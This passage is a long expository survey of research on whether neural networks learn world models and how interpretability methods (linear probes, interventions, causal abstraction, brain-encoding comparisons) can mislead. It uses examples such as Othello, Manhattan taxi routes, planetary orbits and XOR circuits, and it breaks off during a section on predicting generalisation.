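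Ratzon and Barak trained networks to take a position in a row and a shift, and output the new position. Each position had its own input unit, so nothing in the input showed which positions were neighbours. With 20 positions, shifts of at most one place give 58 possible questions, while shifts of up to ten places give 310. A lookup table of answers has to grow with the number of questions, but the rule "add the shift to the position" stays the same. Deep networks trained on long shifts, but not those trained on short ones, arranged their activations along a curve that followed the order of the positions. The maximum shift needed to produce this arrangement grew in proportion to the number of positions. Ratzon and Barak attribute the arrangement to a tendency of deep networks to rely on a few dominant patterns of activation, though they could prove only parts of the argument.

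### Probes, interventions and the definition of a world model

To find out what a network represents, researchers often use a linear probe. They record the activations a for many inputs, take a quantity b whose true value they know for each input, and fit a regression b ≈ Wa + c. If the regression predicts b accurately for new inputs, the activations contain b in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The network may still not use b, so researchers also change the activations to make the probe give a different value of b, and check whether the output changes as it should if the network uses b.

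A successful probe can also be trivial. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "world model", set out conditions to exclude such cases. One of their illustrations is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world w is a living room with the robot in it, the input x is a camera picture, and the output is a command to the motors. Let f₁(x) be the activations at some layer. They contain a world model if there is a simple function g, such as a linear probe, with

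g(f₁(x)) = φ(w),

where φ(w) is a simplified description of the world, for example the robot's position on a floor plan. The equation need only hold approximately. Li and colleagues then add three conditions:

- The model is learned if no equally simple function gets the position directly from the camera picture.
- It is emergent if no simple function gets the position from the motor command.
- It is causal if the position on the floor plan determines some varying aspect of the output, so that changing the encoded position changes the robot's behaviour accordingly.

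The first condition excludes more than one might expect. Counts of how often words occur together in text already contain a rough map of the world's countries and cities, so finding that map inside a language model may reveal little about what the model has computed. Similarly, if a system has n variables, 2n + 1 successive readings of one of them are usually enough to determine the state of the whole system.

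In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and it comes close to meeting all three conditions. One of its units tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The researchers could make the network write positive or negative reviews by fixing that unit at different values.

The definition concerns what is inside the network, so perfect predictions alone do not satisfy it. A lookup table could predict every position in noughts and crosses without containing a model of the game. But the definition is fairly weak, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. It requires a network to represent the current state of the world, but does not require it to represent the rules for how that state changes.

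### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition shows how much a probe for the state can leave open. In arithmetic modulo 12, numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 5 + 9 = 2. A network trained on sums of this kind can place each number on a circle, with 5 at 150° and 9 at 270°. It can then add the angles, which gives 420°, or 60° after a full turn, and 60° is the position of 2. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that a small network trained on addition modulo 113 works in this way. It uses identities such as

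cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v.

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues then found that other networks instead take the midpoint between the two points on the circle. The midpoint of 5 and 9 lies in the direction of 7, and the midpoint of 0 and 2 lies in the direction of 1. Both 1 and 7 lie on the same line through the centre, and every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on this line, so the line gives the answer. The method fails for 4 and 10, which are opposite each other and have their midpoint at the centre. Networks solve this problem by using several circles on which the numbers are spaced differently.

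Both kinds of network give the right sums, and a probe would find the numbers arranged in circles in both. They differ in how strongly they favour the answer. The midpoint of 1 and 1 is on the rim of the circle, while the midpoint of 5 and 9 is only halfway out, so with the second method the signal's strength depends on how far apart the two numbers are. With the first method, it depends only on their sum. To tell the algorithms apart, researchers had to follow the computation from the circles to the output.

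### The geometry of an observer's beliefs

For random processes, a theory of optimal prediction specifies what a network should represent. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tests this theory on a hidden Markov model with three states and three letters. At each step, the process keeps its state with 90% probability and moves to each of the other two with 5% probability. It then produces its state's letter 85% of the time and each of the other letters 7.5% of the time.

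An observer who knows these numbers can update a belief about the hidden state after each letter, as the listener did with the coins. The belief starts at one third for each state. After one A, the probability of the first state is 85%, and after a second A it is 97.5%. Because the three probabilities add up to one, each belief can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. Each letter maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself near one corner. The next letter does the same to that copy, and so on. The beliefs an observer can reach therefore form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

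Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next letter. They fitted a linear probe to predict the three probabilities from the 64 activations in the transformer's last layer. The probe's output reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted the probe to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. The pattern emerged gradually during training. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the probe placed every point at the centre of the triangle.

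In this process, however, beliefs that are close together also lead to similar predictions of the next letter, so the fractal might reflect only those predictions. In a second process, beliefs can differ even when the predictions for the next bit are the same. This process produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1, and then starts again. Someone who has seen the first bit of a group cannot predict the second, but needs to remember the first to predict the third.

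An observer of this process can hold 36 distinct beliefs about its hidden state. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between these beliefs with the distances between the corresponding points that a probe found in the network, and got an R² (the share of variation that a fit accounts for) of 0.95. When they used distances between next-bit predictions instead of beliefs, R² was only 0.31. The network had therefore kept information that is useful only for predicting later bits. This information was spread across the layers, so the probe had to combine all of them.

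The task does not require this arrangement. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the second task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. They did not test whether their own networks use the geometry to update beliefs, which would require intervening on the activations.

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, extended the test to sequences that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can produce. One of their processes has four letters, and two numbers, x and z, are enough to predict it. Both start at 0. The letters have the probabilities

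¼(1 + cz), ¼(1 − cz), ¼(1 + cx) and ¼(1 − cx),

where c is about 0.27. After the first letter, z becomes (z + c)/(1 + cz) and x becomes −0.96x/(1 + cz). The other letters have similar rules. At the start each letter has a probability of 25%, but once the first letter has appeared, its probability of appearing again is 26.9%.

Riechers and colleagues call the description quantum because it uses the formulas for repeated measurements on a qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory. The network itself is an ordinary computer program. Another of their processes has a three-dimensional description but no finite quantum one.

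A linear probe recovered the compact description from both transformers and older types of network. Riechers and colleagues compared the angles between pairs of points in the theory with those in the probe's output, and found an R² of at least 0.99 for every process. An approximation that uses only the last three letters reached an R² of between 0.42 and 0.56 for the quantum process and 0.36 for the third process. This rules out one rival description, but a better classical approximation might fit more closely. The result makes most sense in terms of the predictive state representations described earlier, which keep the numbers needed to predict the future without using hidden states.

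### Two generators behind one set of data

The probabilities of the sequences determine the geometry in these experiments, which is that of optimal prediction. Riechers and colleagues state that the geometry depends only on the process, not on the model that generated it, since the network "only sees data". Shai and colleagues also note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same process.

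The two models of an ion channel from the section on hidden Markov models show what this means for probes. They give every record of open and closed periods the same probability, but differ on how often the channel reopens from its second closed state. Suppose that a channel was open and then closed. An observer who accepts one of the models can calculate the probability that the channel is now in the second closed state:

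| Steps since the channel was last open | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 37% | 74% |
| 3 | 38% | 76% |

Before rounding, the second figure is always twice the first. If a linear probe recovers model 1's probability from a network's activations, doubling the probe's weights recovers model 2's probability with the same R², so the probe would seem to confirm whichever model the researcher had in mind.

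Examining other parts of the network would not help either. Training depends on the data and on settings such as the random seed, so any network trained on records from model 1 could equally have come from records of model 2. If researchers trained many networks on each model's records, any differences between the two groups would be due to chance. The same is true of the two coins behind the screen and the computer that imitates them.

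Researchers can still learn something new about the data from a network's activations, such as how many numbers a good predictor has to track. They can also use the activations to distinguish generators that differ in their probabilities. But if nobody has recorded what happens when someone forces the channel into a particular state, the network has no information about it.

### Legal moves without the whole board

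In board games, the state of the process is usually also the state that a predictor needs. Othello players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board and flipping each other's discs. A network given only a list of moves has to compute the position of the discs to predict which moves are legal. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues found that probes could recover the board from such a network, and that changing the encoded board changed the moves it predicted. Nanda and colleagues later showed that linear probes work much better if they label each disc as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researcher described the quantity in the wrong terms.

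Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested how Othello networks generalise. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network further on 100 examples, and repeated this with 100 different sets of labels. A network that generalises according to the board should give the same label to different sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and should not systematically give the same label to different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer scored 0.70 on the first test and 0.62 on the second, although the move it rated most likely was legal 99.9% of the time.

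The transformer was worse at telling two different boards apart when they allowed the same legal moves, scoring 0.46, compared with 0.63 when the legal moves differed. Vafa and colleagues conclude that networks often recover only enough of the board to work out the next move.

Their other results complicate this conclusion. A transformer not previously trained on Othello scored higher than the trained one on telling boards apart (0.84), and about the same on the first test. But the trained transformer was better at identifying which colour had more discs, with 95.6% accuracy against 75.4%. Training on Othello had evidently given the network useful information about the board that the tests with random labels did not show.

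### A good map and a lost driver

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed why legal moves are weak evidence in an earlier study, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are tall, a program that picks one at random, without any information about the board, nearly always makes a legal move (in more than 99% of positions with 1,000 rows). Telling two positions apart may require looking many moves ahead.

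They applied this idea to taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each ride is recorded as an origin, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "south-west". They trained transformers on shortest routes, slightly perturbed shortest routes, or random walks. The predicted turns were legal nearly 100% of the time, and probes suggested that the activations encoded the taxi's location.

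Vafa and colleagues then used two stricter tests. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different intersections, it should identify the continuations that are possible from one but not the other. The networks did poorly on these tests. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from the networks' routes, it contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Performance also fell sharply when the researchers forced the taxi to make detours. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the map.

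In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the network trained on random walks and found a mostly accurate map. At the best layer, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also edited the activations to move the taxi's encoded position next to its destination, and checked whether the next predicted turn would reach the destination from there. It did in at least one test ride for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. This is a lenient standard, but it shows that the network uses the encoded position.

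The evidence for streets is somewhat weaker. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted the code for one intersection and then a turn, the code for the correct next intersection grew more than any other in 76.6% of cases and was among the five that grew most in 93.3%. The network also encodes the direction of the destination. Without this information, it still made legal turns but seldom reached distant destinations.

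They trace the illegal moves to the way the network stores the map. The network has to fit the codes for thousands of intersections into a small part of its activations, so the codes overlap. The typical ride began 9 moves from its destination in training and 32 moves away in the test used to reconstruct the map. Far from the destination and late in a ride, the signal for the true intersection weakens, and the code for another intersection can become stronger. The network then predicts a turn that would be legal somewhere else. This explanation passes a causal test, in which removing the interfering signals eliminated 63% to 90% of the probability of an illegal move, depending on the type of failure.

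Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection, 94 of which had failed one of the stricter tests. The network had encoded the correct intersection after both routes in every pair, including those 94. The failures came later, in the continuations of the routes. When they moved the destination further away but kept the routes the same, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

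The codes for intersections with the same legal turns also lie close together, much as the Othello networks confused boards with the same legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues consider this an advantage because a network that confuses two such intersections will still make a legal turn and can recover its position afterwards.

Vafa and colleagues defined recovery by the routes a network allows. The network still falls short of that definition, since it made an illegal move on 8.5% of the longer rides. But they were wrong to infer from incoherent routes that the map was incoherent. A driver with a bad map can make the same wrong turns as a driver who has a good map but keeps losing their place. Distinguishing the two cases required changing the network's activations, not just observing its outputs. Beckmann and colleagues traced the failures in detail only for the network trained on random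 walks, so other networks with similar failures may have bad maps.

### Orbits without a force law

The second study by Vafa and colleagues also asked whether a network can get from Kepler to Newton. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later derived this from a force between the sun and a planet,

F = G·m₁m₂ / r²,

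where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* argues that what Newton added was mainly compression. A single law covered the orbits, falling apples and the tides, while predictions of the planets' positions hardly improved.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of positions, each from a different simulated solar system. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet stays where it is.

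They then trained the network further to output the force on a planet. For our solar system, they gave it the correct force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger test with about 10,000 systems, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's predictions. It returned a different law for each of five samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. When they replaced the network with a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

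The results show that the predictions did not follow Newton's law, but they do not show that the network computes the formulas the search program found. The program could combine only sines, cosines and a few other operations, and it had to fit a formula to inaccurate predictions.

The network might not have represented force because it could predict the orbits without it. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse, and Kepler's laws predict such orbits as well as Newton's do. A planet's mass also has almost no effect on its path if the sun is much heavier, although the force depends on it. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed the problem with mass by repeating the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the search still returned a nonsensical law. In the test on our solar system, they had scaled the forces so that mass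 did not matter.

The first point doesn't fully explain the network's failure either. Someone who knew only Kepler's ellipses could still measure the distance to the sun at each point, and could see from a few examples that the force falls with the square of that distance. The network's failure suggests that distance was hard to get from its activations.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found a likely cause. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. When Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the learned codes, it recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. The network predicted positions so precisely that its later layers may contain a better map, but a poor map at the start makes distances harder to compute.

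They therefore trained new transformers on simulated orbits with the coordinates entered as plain numbers. They also added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the networks to correct small errors before they could build up. Finally, they varied how many past positions a network could use:

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
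| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A network given 100 past positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it, but a network given only two has too little information to fit the curve and has to work from the current motion. In Newton's mechanics, two successive positions are enough to predict the next one if the time between them is short and the sun's mass is known, as it was here.

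Liu and colleagues describe the network with two positions as having discovered a Newtonian model. The probes support a more limited conclusion. Let r₀, r₁ and r₂ be three successive positions and Δt the time between them. The acceleration is then approximately

(r₂ − 2r₁ + r₀) / Δt².

On a circular orbit of radius 1 with their time step of 0.2 and a true acceleration of 1, this formula gives 0.997. The inputs are r₀ and r₁, and the correct output is r₂, so for much of an orbit the force is close to a weighted sum of the inputs and the output. A probe might therefore find the force in any network that solves the task accurately. Li and colleagues' conditions treat the input and the output separately, so they do not strictly exclude this case, although they were meant to exclude trivial results of this kind. Intervening on the encoded force would be a better test, but Liu and colleagues did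 not do this, nor did they repeat the search for a formula.

The researchers restricted the history to two positions because they knew that Newton's equation requires no more. Networks with longer histories predicted more accurately, because fitting a whole ellipse reduces the effect of noise. Someone selecting a network by test score would therefore have chosen the Keplerian one.

That choice would not have been a mistake for these data, because both descriptions of an undisturbed orbit are correct. The difference matters only when something disturbs the orbit. If a second heavy planet came close, the path would no longer be an ellipse, but Newton's law would still give the forces. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with a Newtonian model would handle such unfamiliar situations better.

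## Inferring a shared mechanism from good fit or from a look inside the network

Beckmann and colleagues could compare the map inside their network with the real streets of Manhattan. Neuroscientists who compare a network with the brain can't check its mechanism this way, because nobody knows in detail how the brain recognises a face or a chair. They often infer that the two probably work in similar ways because the network accurately predicts the brain's responses. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of networks, instead infer from a network's activations that it computes its answers by a particular method.

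Correctly identifying how a network performs a task does not show that the brain does it the same way. The small network that Nanda and colleagues examined adds numbers by turning them into angles, but concluding that schoolchildren do the same would require evidence about how they add.

### Mapping a network onto a brain

In a typical study, a person in a scanner and a trained network both receive the same pictures. For each picture, one layer of the network has activations x₁, …, xₚ. For each small region of the brain, the researcher fits weights so that

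response ≈ w₁x₁ + … + wₚxₚ,

and tests the weighted sum on new pictures. Neuroscientists call this an encoding model. It works like a linear probe, except that the quantity it predicts belongs to a different system.

Some mapping of this kind is hard to avoid, since nobody expects a particular unit to match a particular neuron. But the mapping hides differences between networks. Suppose one network has two units, one for an object's height h and one for its width w, while a second network has units for h + w and h − w. If a brain region responds only to height, both networks fit it equally well, because h = ½(h + w) + ½(h − w). In general, if one network's activations are an invertible weighted mixture of another's, unrestricted linear fitting produces the same predictions from both.

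Networks that differ more can also fit about equally well. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine network designs with activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. After training and fitting, all nine predicted this activity well.

### Whether the best-fitting model is the right one

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether such comparisons identify the right model when the researchers know which one it is. They used human judgments about photographs of 1,854 objects. In each trial, a person saw three photographs and chose the odd one out.

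Avitan and Golan took 20 vision networks with different designs and training. For each network, they fitted a matrix that reweights and mixes the activations, and calculated the similarity S of every pair of pictures from the result. The probability of choosing a from the pictures a, b and c is then

P(a) = exp(S_bc/T) / (exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)),

where T controls how random the choices are. Suppose a dog and a cat have a similarity of 3, and each has a similarity of 1 to a car. The model then chooses the car 79% of the time if T = 1, and 68% of the time if T = 1.4. People often disagree about these choices, and one person's answer matched the most common answer among the others only 67.8% of the time. Avitan and Golan therefore set T for each network so that its simulated answers varied as much as people's do.

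With the most flexible fitting, several networks predicted human judgments nearly as well as this disagreement allows, and none was significantly better than the rest. The researchers then fitted one network to 4.5 million human judgments, used it to generate synthetic judgments, and fitted all 20 networks to those from scratch. If the method works, the network that generated the data should predict new synthetic judgments best. They did this 30 times with each network as the generator, for 18 amounts of data.

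Guessing would identify the generator 5% of the time. With a few thousand judgments, the method succeeded less than 20% of the time, and with 100,000, which is typical of smaller experiments, less than 50%. Even with 4.2 million, it succeeded less than 80% of the time. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights did not help. When the method had to identify only the generator's type of training, such as learning from labelled or captioned pictures, it succeeded 73.7% of the time.

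The errors favoured one network, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, which often fit data from other networks best. Networks whose similarities had to change a lot to match human judgments were hard to identify as the source of their own data. For example, a network that groups objects by colour might put a strawberry with a red car. Heavy reweighting can make it put the strawberry with a banana, as people do, but its synthetic judgments then resemble those of a network that grouped objects by kind from the start. The second network probably has an advantage in fitting those judgments, because the fitting procedure penalises large changes and the colour-based network has to make them again.

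Restricting the fitting made the generator easier to identify but made the networks' predictions of human judgments less accurate. A researcher who chooses the method that predicts best will therefore tend to choose one that distinguishes poorly between models. Avitan and Golan recommend showing pictures on which the models disagree, limiting how the fitting can combine activations, and building models that need less adjustment.

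A success rate near 80% is far better than guessing, so good fit carries some information about which model is right. But in the simulations the right model is always one of the 20 candidates, which cannot be the case when the candidates are artificial networks and the system being modeled is a brain. The rates also depend on the networks and the task, and Avitan and Golan do not claim that the rates hold for recordings of brain activity.

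### Models whose wiring we can read

*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes a test on a simulated zebrafish whose wiring the researchers knew. In the simulation, one group of neurons depends on input from another. A model without structural constraints largely missed the connections between the groups and relied on connections within the receiving group. A second model, given a list of which connections between the groups exist but not their strengths, recovered which ones excite, which inhibit, and the pattern of their strengths. When the researchers pushed both models into an extreme state and let them settle, the unconstrained model produced oscillations that the simulated fish does not have, while the constrained model closely matched the fish.

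The researchers could read off the connections in both models, so they knew how the unconstrained model worked, but it was still wrong about the fish. A list of connections helped the other model, but that list supplied part of the answer in advance. For a real animal, the list would have to come from anatomy.

*Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) reports a similar gap for models trained on the current and voltage of a simulated nerve cell. A model that recovered the cell's hidden states had not necessarily recovered the rules by which those states change.

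### The dispute over networks as models of vision

Many neuroscientists compare the layers of an image-classifying network with the ventral visual stream, the series of brain areas that people use to recognise objects. According to *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022), the case for these networks rests on three findings: they classify photographs more accurately than any other model, best predict people's mistakes, and best predict brain responses. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* (Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues) mentions another success, in which a network predicted neurons' responses to unfamiliar images much better than traditional models did.

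Bowers and colleagues deny that good predictions make neural networks good models of human vision. Ordinary photographs seldom reveal which features a prediction depends on. A photograph of an elephant shows both its shape and its skin, so a network that relies mainly on texture will usually agree with people, who rely mainly on shape. If someone fills the outline of a cat with elephant skin, most people still see a cat, but many networks classify the picture as an elephant. Bowers and colleagues therefore want theorists to explain the results of experiments that vary specific factors to test hypotheses, instead of competing to make the best predictions.

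In a published reply, Schrimpf and his co-authors object that the critics offer no alternative models and avoid the public benchmarks. The objection is a good reason to keep using networks for prediction, but the best available predictor may still have the wrong mechanism. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend networks as a general framework for psychology that can cover many mental processes at once and still address individual findings. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, agree with the critics on the facts. They report that networks' strategies differ more from humans' as networks become larger and more accurate, but think that better data and learning algorithms could correct this.

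Some evidence suggests that training can reduce a mismatch between networks and people. In *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) found that standard networks have unusual trouble with images covered in fine random noise, and less trouble than people with smoother, blotchier noise. After training on noisy images, the networks behaved more like people, predicted how much noise a person could tolerate in a particular image, and corresponded better to brain activity. The standard networks' failure is therefore not inherent to neural networks. But people recognise objects in noise without such training, so the networks may have acquired the ability differently.

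Similar responses in a controlled experiment do not prove a shared mechanism either. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* reports that networks and people responded the same way to one manipulation of the images. The researchers suggest that the similarity may have come from the images rather than from anything built into the networks.

Researchers disagree partly about what a model of vision has to reproduce. Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021), in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, argue that researchers often don't know which human functions a network should share, and so cannot say which failures refute it. Colaço and colleagues advise modellers to name the features of a network that they attribute to the brain. Researchers don't claim that the brain has the same number of units as the network, for example,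 but many claim that successive layers match successive brain areas. Sexton and Love tested that claim by mapping brain activity into a network and checking how well the network then classified objects. Even activity from early visual areas worked only when they mapped it to a late layer. This result counts against a layer-by-layer match, but not against every use of networks to explain vision.

### Several circuits for one network

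A network is much easier to examine than a brain, because researchers can read and change every number in it and repeat an experiment exactly. They still need to decide what the numbers mean. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation of a network as a circuit together with a mapping. The circuit is a subset of the units and connections that leads from inputs to outputs, and the mapping gives the activations a meaning. In a network that recognises rectangles, for example, some units might detect edges, others right angles, and a final one might check that there are four of them.

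The mapping can be ambiguous even in a tiny network. XOR outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. Suppose a network computes XOR with two units, u = a + 2b and v = 2a + b, by passing their sum through a tent-shaped function that is 1 at 3 and falls to 0 at 0 and 6.

| a | b | u | v | u + v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
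| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

If we count u as "on" above 0.5 and v as "on" above 2.5, u means "at least one input is 1" and v means "both inputs are 1". On this counting interpretation, the network computes "at least one but not both". If we instead put both thresholds at 1.5, u copies b and v copies a. On this copying interpretation, the network stores the inputs and compares them at the end. Both interpretations agree with every row of the table.

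Interventions provide a stricter test. We can run the network on a = 0 and b = 0 but set u to 1, the value it has when only a is 1. The counting interpretation predicts an output of 1, because u now indicates at least one input and v does not indicate both. But the sum is 1, where the tent's height is 1/3, so the output is closer to 0. The copying interpretation fails a similar test. If we run the network on a = 1 and b = 0 but set u to 2, the value it has when only b is 1, this interpretation predicts 0, but the output is 2/3. An explanation's interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps whose results it predicts correctly.

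Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, then enumerated its circuits. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each had an average of 535.8 interpretations as a combination of logic gates, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. They also looked for units whose activations matched the intermediate steps of two candidate algorithms. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm, so interventions did not show which algorithm the network used here.

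As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match that passed the intervention test. Networks trained on several logic tasks at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but the number stopped falling at about four tasks. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out either.

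Some of these explanations are compatible. If a network has two pathways that can each produce the answer, a circuit with either one alone is sufficient, so it would be a mistake to call either one the mechanism. XOR also has only four possible inputs, which leaves a lot of room for alternatives. But the same problem appeared in a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, whose last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits.

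### Plausible findings in untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. The analysis had tested a very large number of places without correcting for the number of tests. If a test wrongly flags one place in a thousand, it will wrongly flag about 50 in a scan with 50,000 places.

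*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects similar cases in which probes, maps of influential inputs, and methods that search for interpretable features produced plausible findings in neural networks with random weights. In the paper's own demonstration, a probe on an untrained copy of the language model BERT predicted better than chance whether a film review was positive. This is possible because random weights scramble the words of a review without erasing them, so a probe can still learn which scrambled patterns go with words like "awful".

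A simple remedy is to apply the same method to many networks with the same design and random weights. If k of B random networks score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is (k + 1) / (B + 1). In a test with 20 random networks, probes for the sentiment of reviews did better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks.

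With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%, so a trained network has to beat all of them to reach the usual 5% threshold. Failing to do so is weak evidence that the network learned nothing from training, especially as the later layers of BERT showed an upward trend. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues call the correction a very low bar, because it removes findings that any network would yield but does not distinguish between two explanations of a trained one. They want researchers to state which questions an explanation should answer, which forms it may take and how they will measure its errors, and then to report how many explanations remain.

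### Matching any algorithm to any network

The theory of causal abstraction is an attempt to define when an algorithm accurately describes a network. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), it is meant partly to rule out "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with the network's internal workings. Roughly, an algorithm abstracts a network if changing a step of the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations. Because networks often spread one quantity over many units, researchers look for an invertible function φ that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, with separate coordinates for each variable of the algorithm. They then swap one variable's coordinates, convert the result back into activations, and let the network continue.

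In the XOR example, we can use (2v − u)/3 and (2u − v)/3 as the new coordinates, which equal a and b. The copying interpretation then passes every swap. For example, if we run the network on a = 1 and b = 0 and swap in b = 1, u and v both become 3, and the network correctly outputs 0. The earlier test failed only because it changed u without changing v. No linear φ makes the counting interpretation pass every swap.

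But if φ can be any invertible function, the counting interpretation passes every test as well. The four inputs produce four different pairs of activations, so φ can work as a lookup table. For every swap, it only needs to map the new coordinates to some pair of activations that gives the output the algorithm predicts, and such pairs always exist.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, in general, if φ is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the network has enough units in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables. Most of these assumptions seem reasonable for language models.

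The researchers then tested language models of several sizes on sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Anna". The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Only the larger models learned the task, but with a flexible φ the algorithm matched models of every size, and it matched untrained ones perfectly, even on sentences not used to fit φ. In a different task, the search failed for one algorithm, which stayed at about 50% whatever kind of φ they used, possibly because even the most flexible one was not flexible enough.

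One reply is to require φ to be linear. In the largest model, the linear match improved as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training, as we would expect if it measured something the model had learned. The complexity required is also informative, since simpler functions were enough later in training. But there is good evidence that networks encode some quantities nonlinearly, and a linear φ could miss those. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Untrained networks can at least serve as a control, because if φ can match the algorithm to a network with random weights, much of the match evidently comes from φ itself.

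In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) maintain that a trained network contains one true explanation of its behaviour. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the network's activations layer by layer. Explanatory faithfulness is a sensible goal, and it rules out explanations that only reproduce the outputs. But an algorithm with steps like "the giver is the person named first" does not specify any activations. To compare its steps with the network's activations, a researcher has to translate one into the other, and the theorem shows how much the result depends on that translation.

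### Predicting what a network will do with new inputs

An explanation can also gain support by correctly predicting something nobody has observed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites several calls for interpretability research to make claims that others can falsify and reproduce. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tests predictions of this kind on 270 small transformers that classify strings of brackets.

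Transformers were trained to classify strings of brackets, and two rules fit the training data equally well. One accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The other also requires every closing bracket to come after its partner. The string "())(" satisfies only the first rule, because its first three symbols include two closing brackets and only one opening bracket. The training data contained no strings that satisfied only the first rule. All the transformers classified at least 99% of strings like those in training correctly, but when tested on strings like "())(", some followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A few accepted any string that began with an opening bracket.

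The researchers tried to use a transformer's behaviour on ordinary strings alone to predict which rule it would follow. They looked at its attention heads, which determine how much each position in a string contributes to the result. Some transformers had a head that separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the rest. These transformers usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings.

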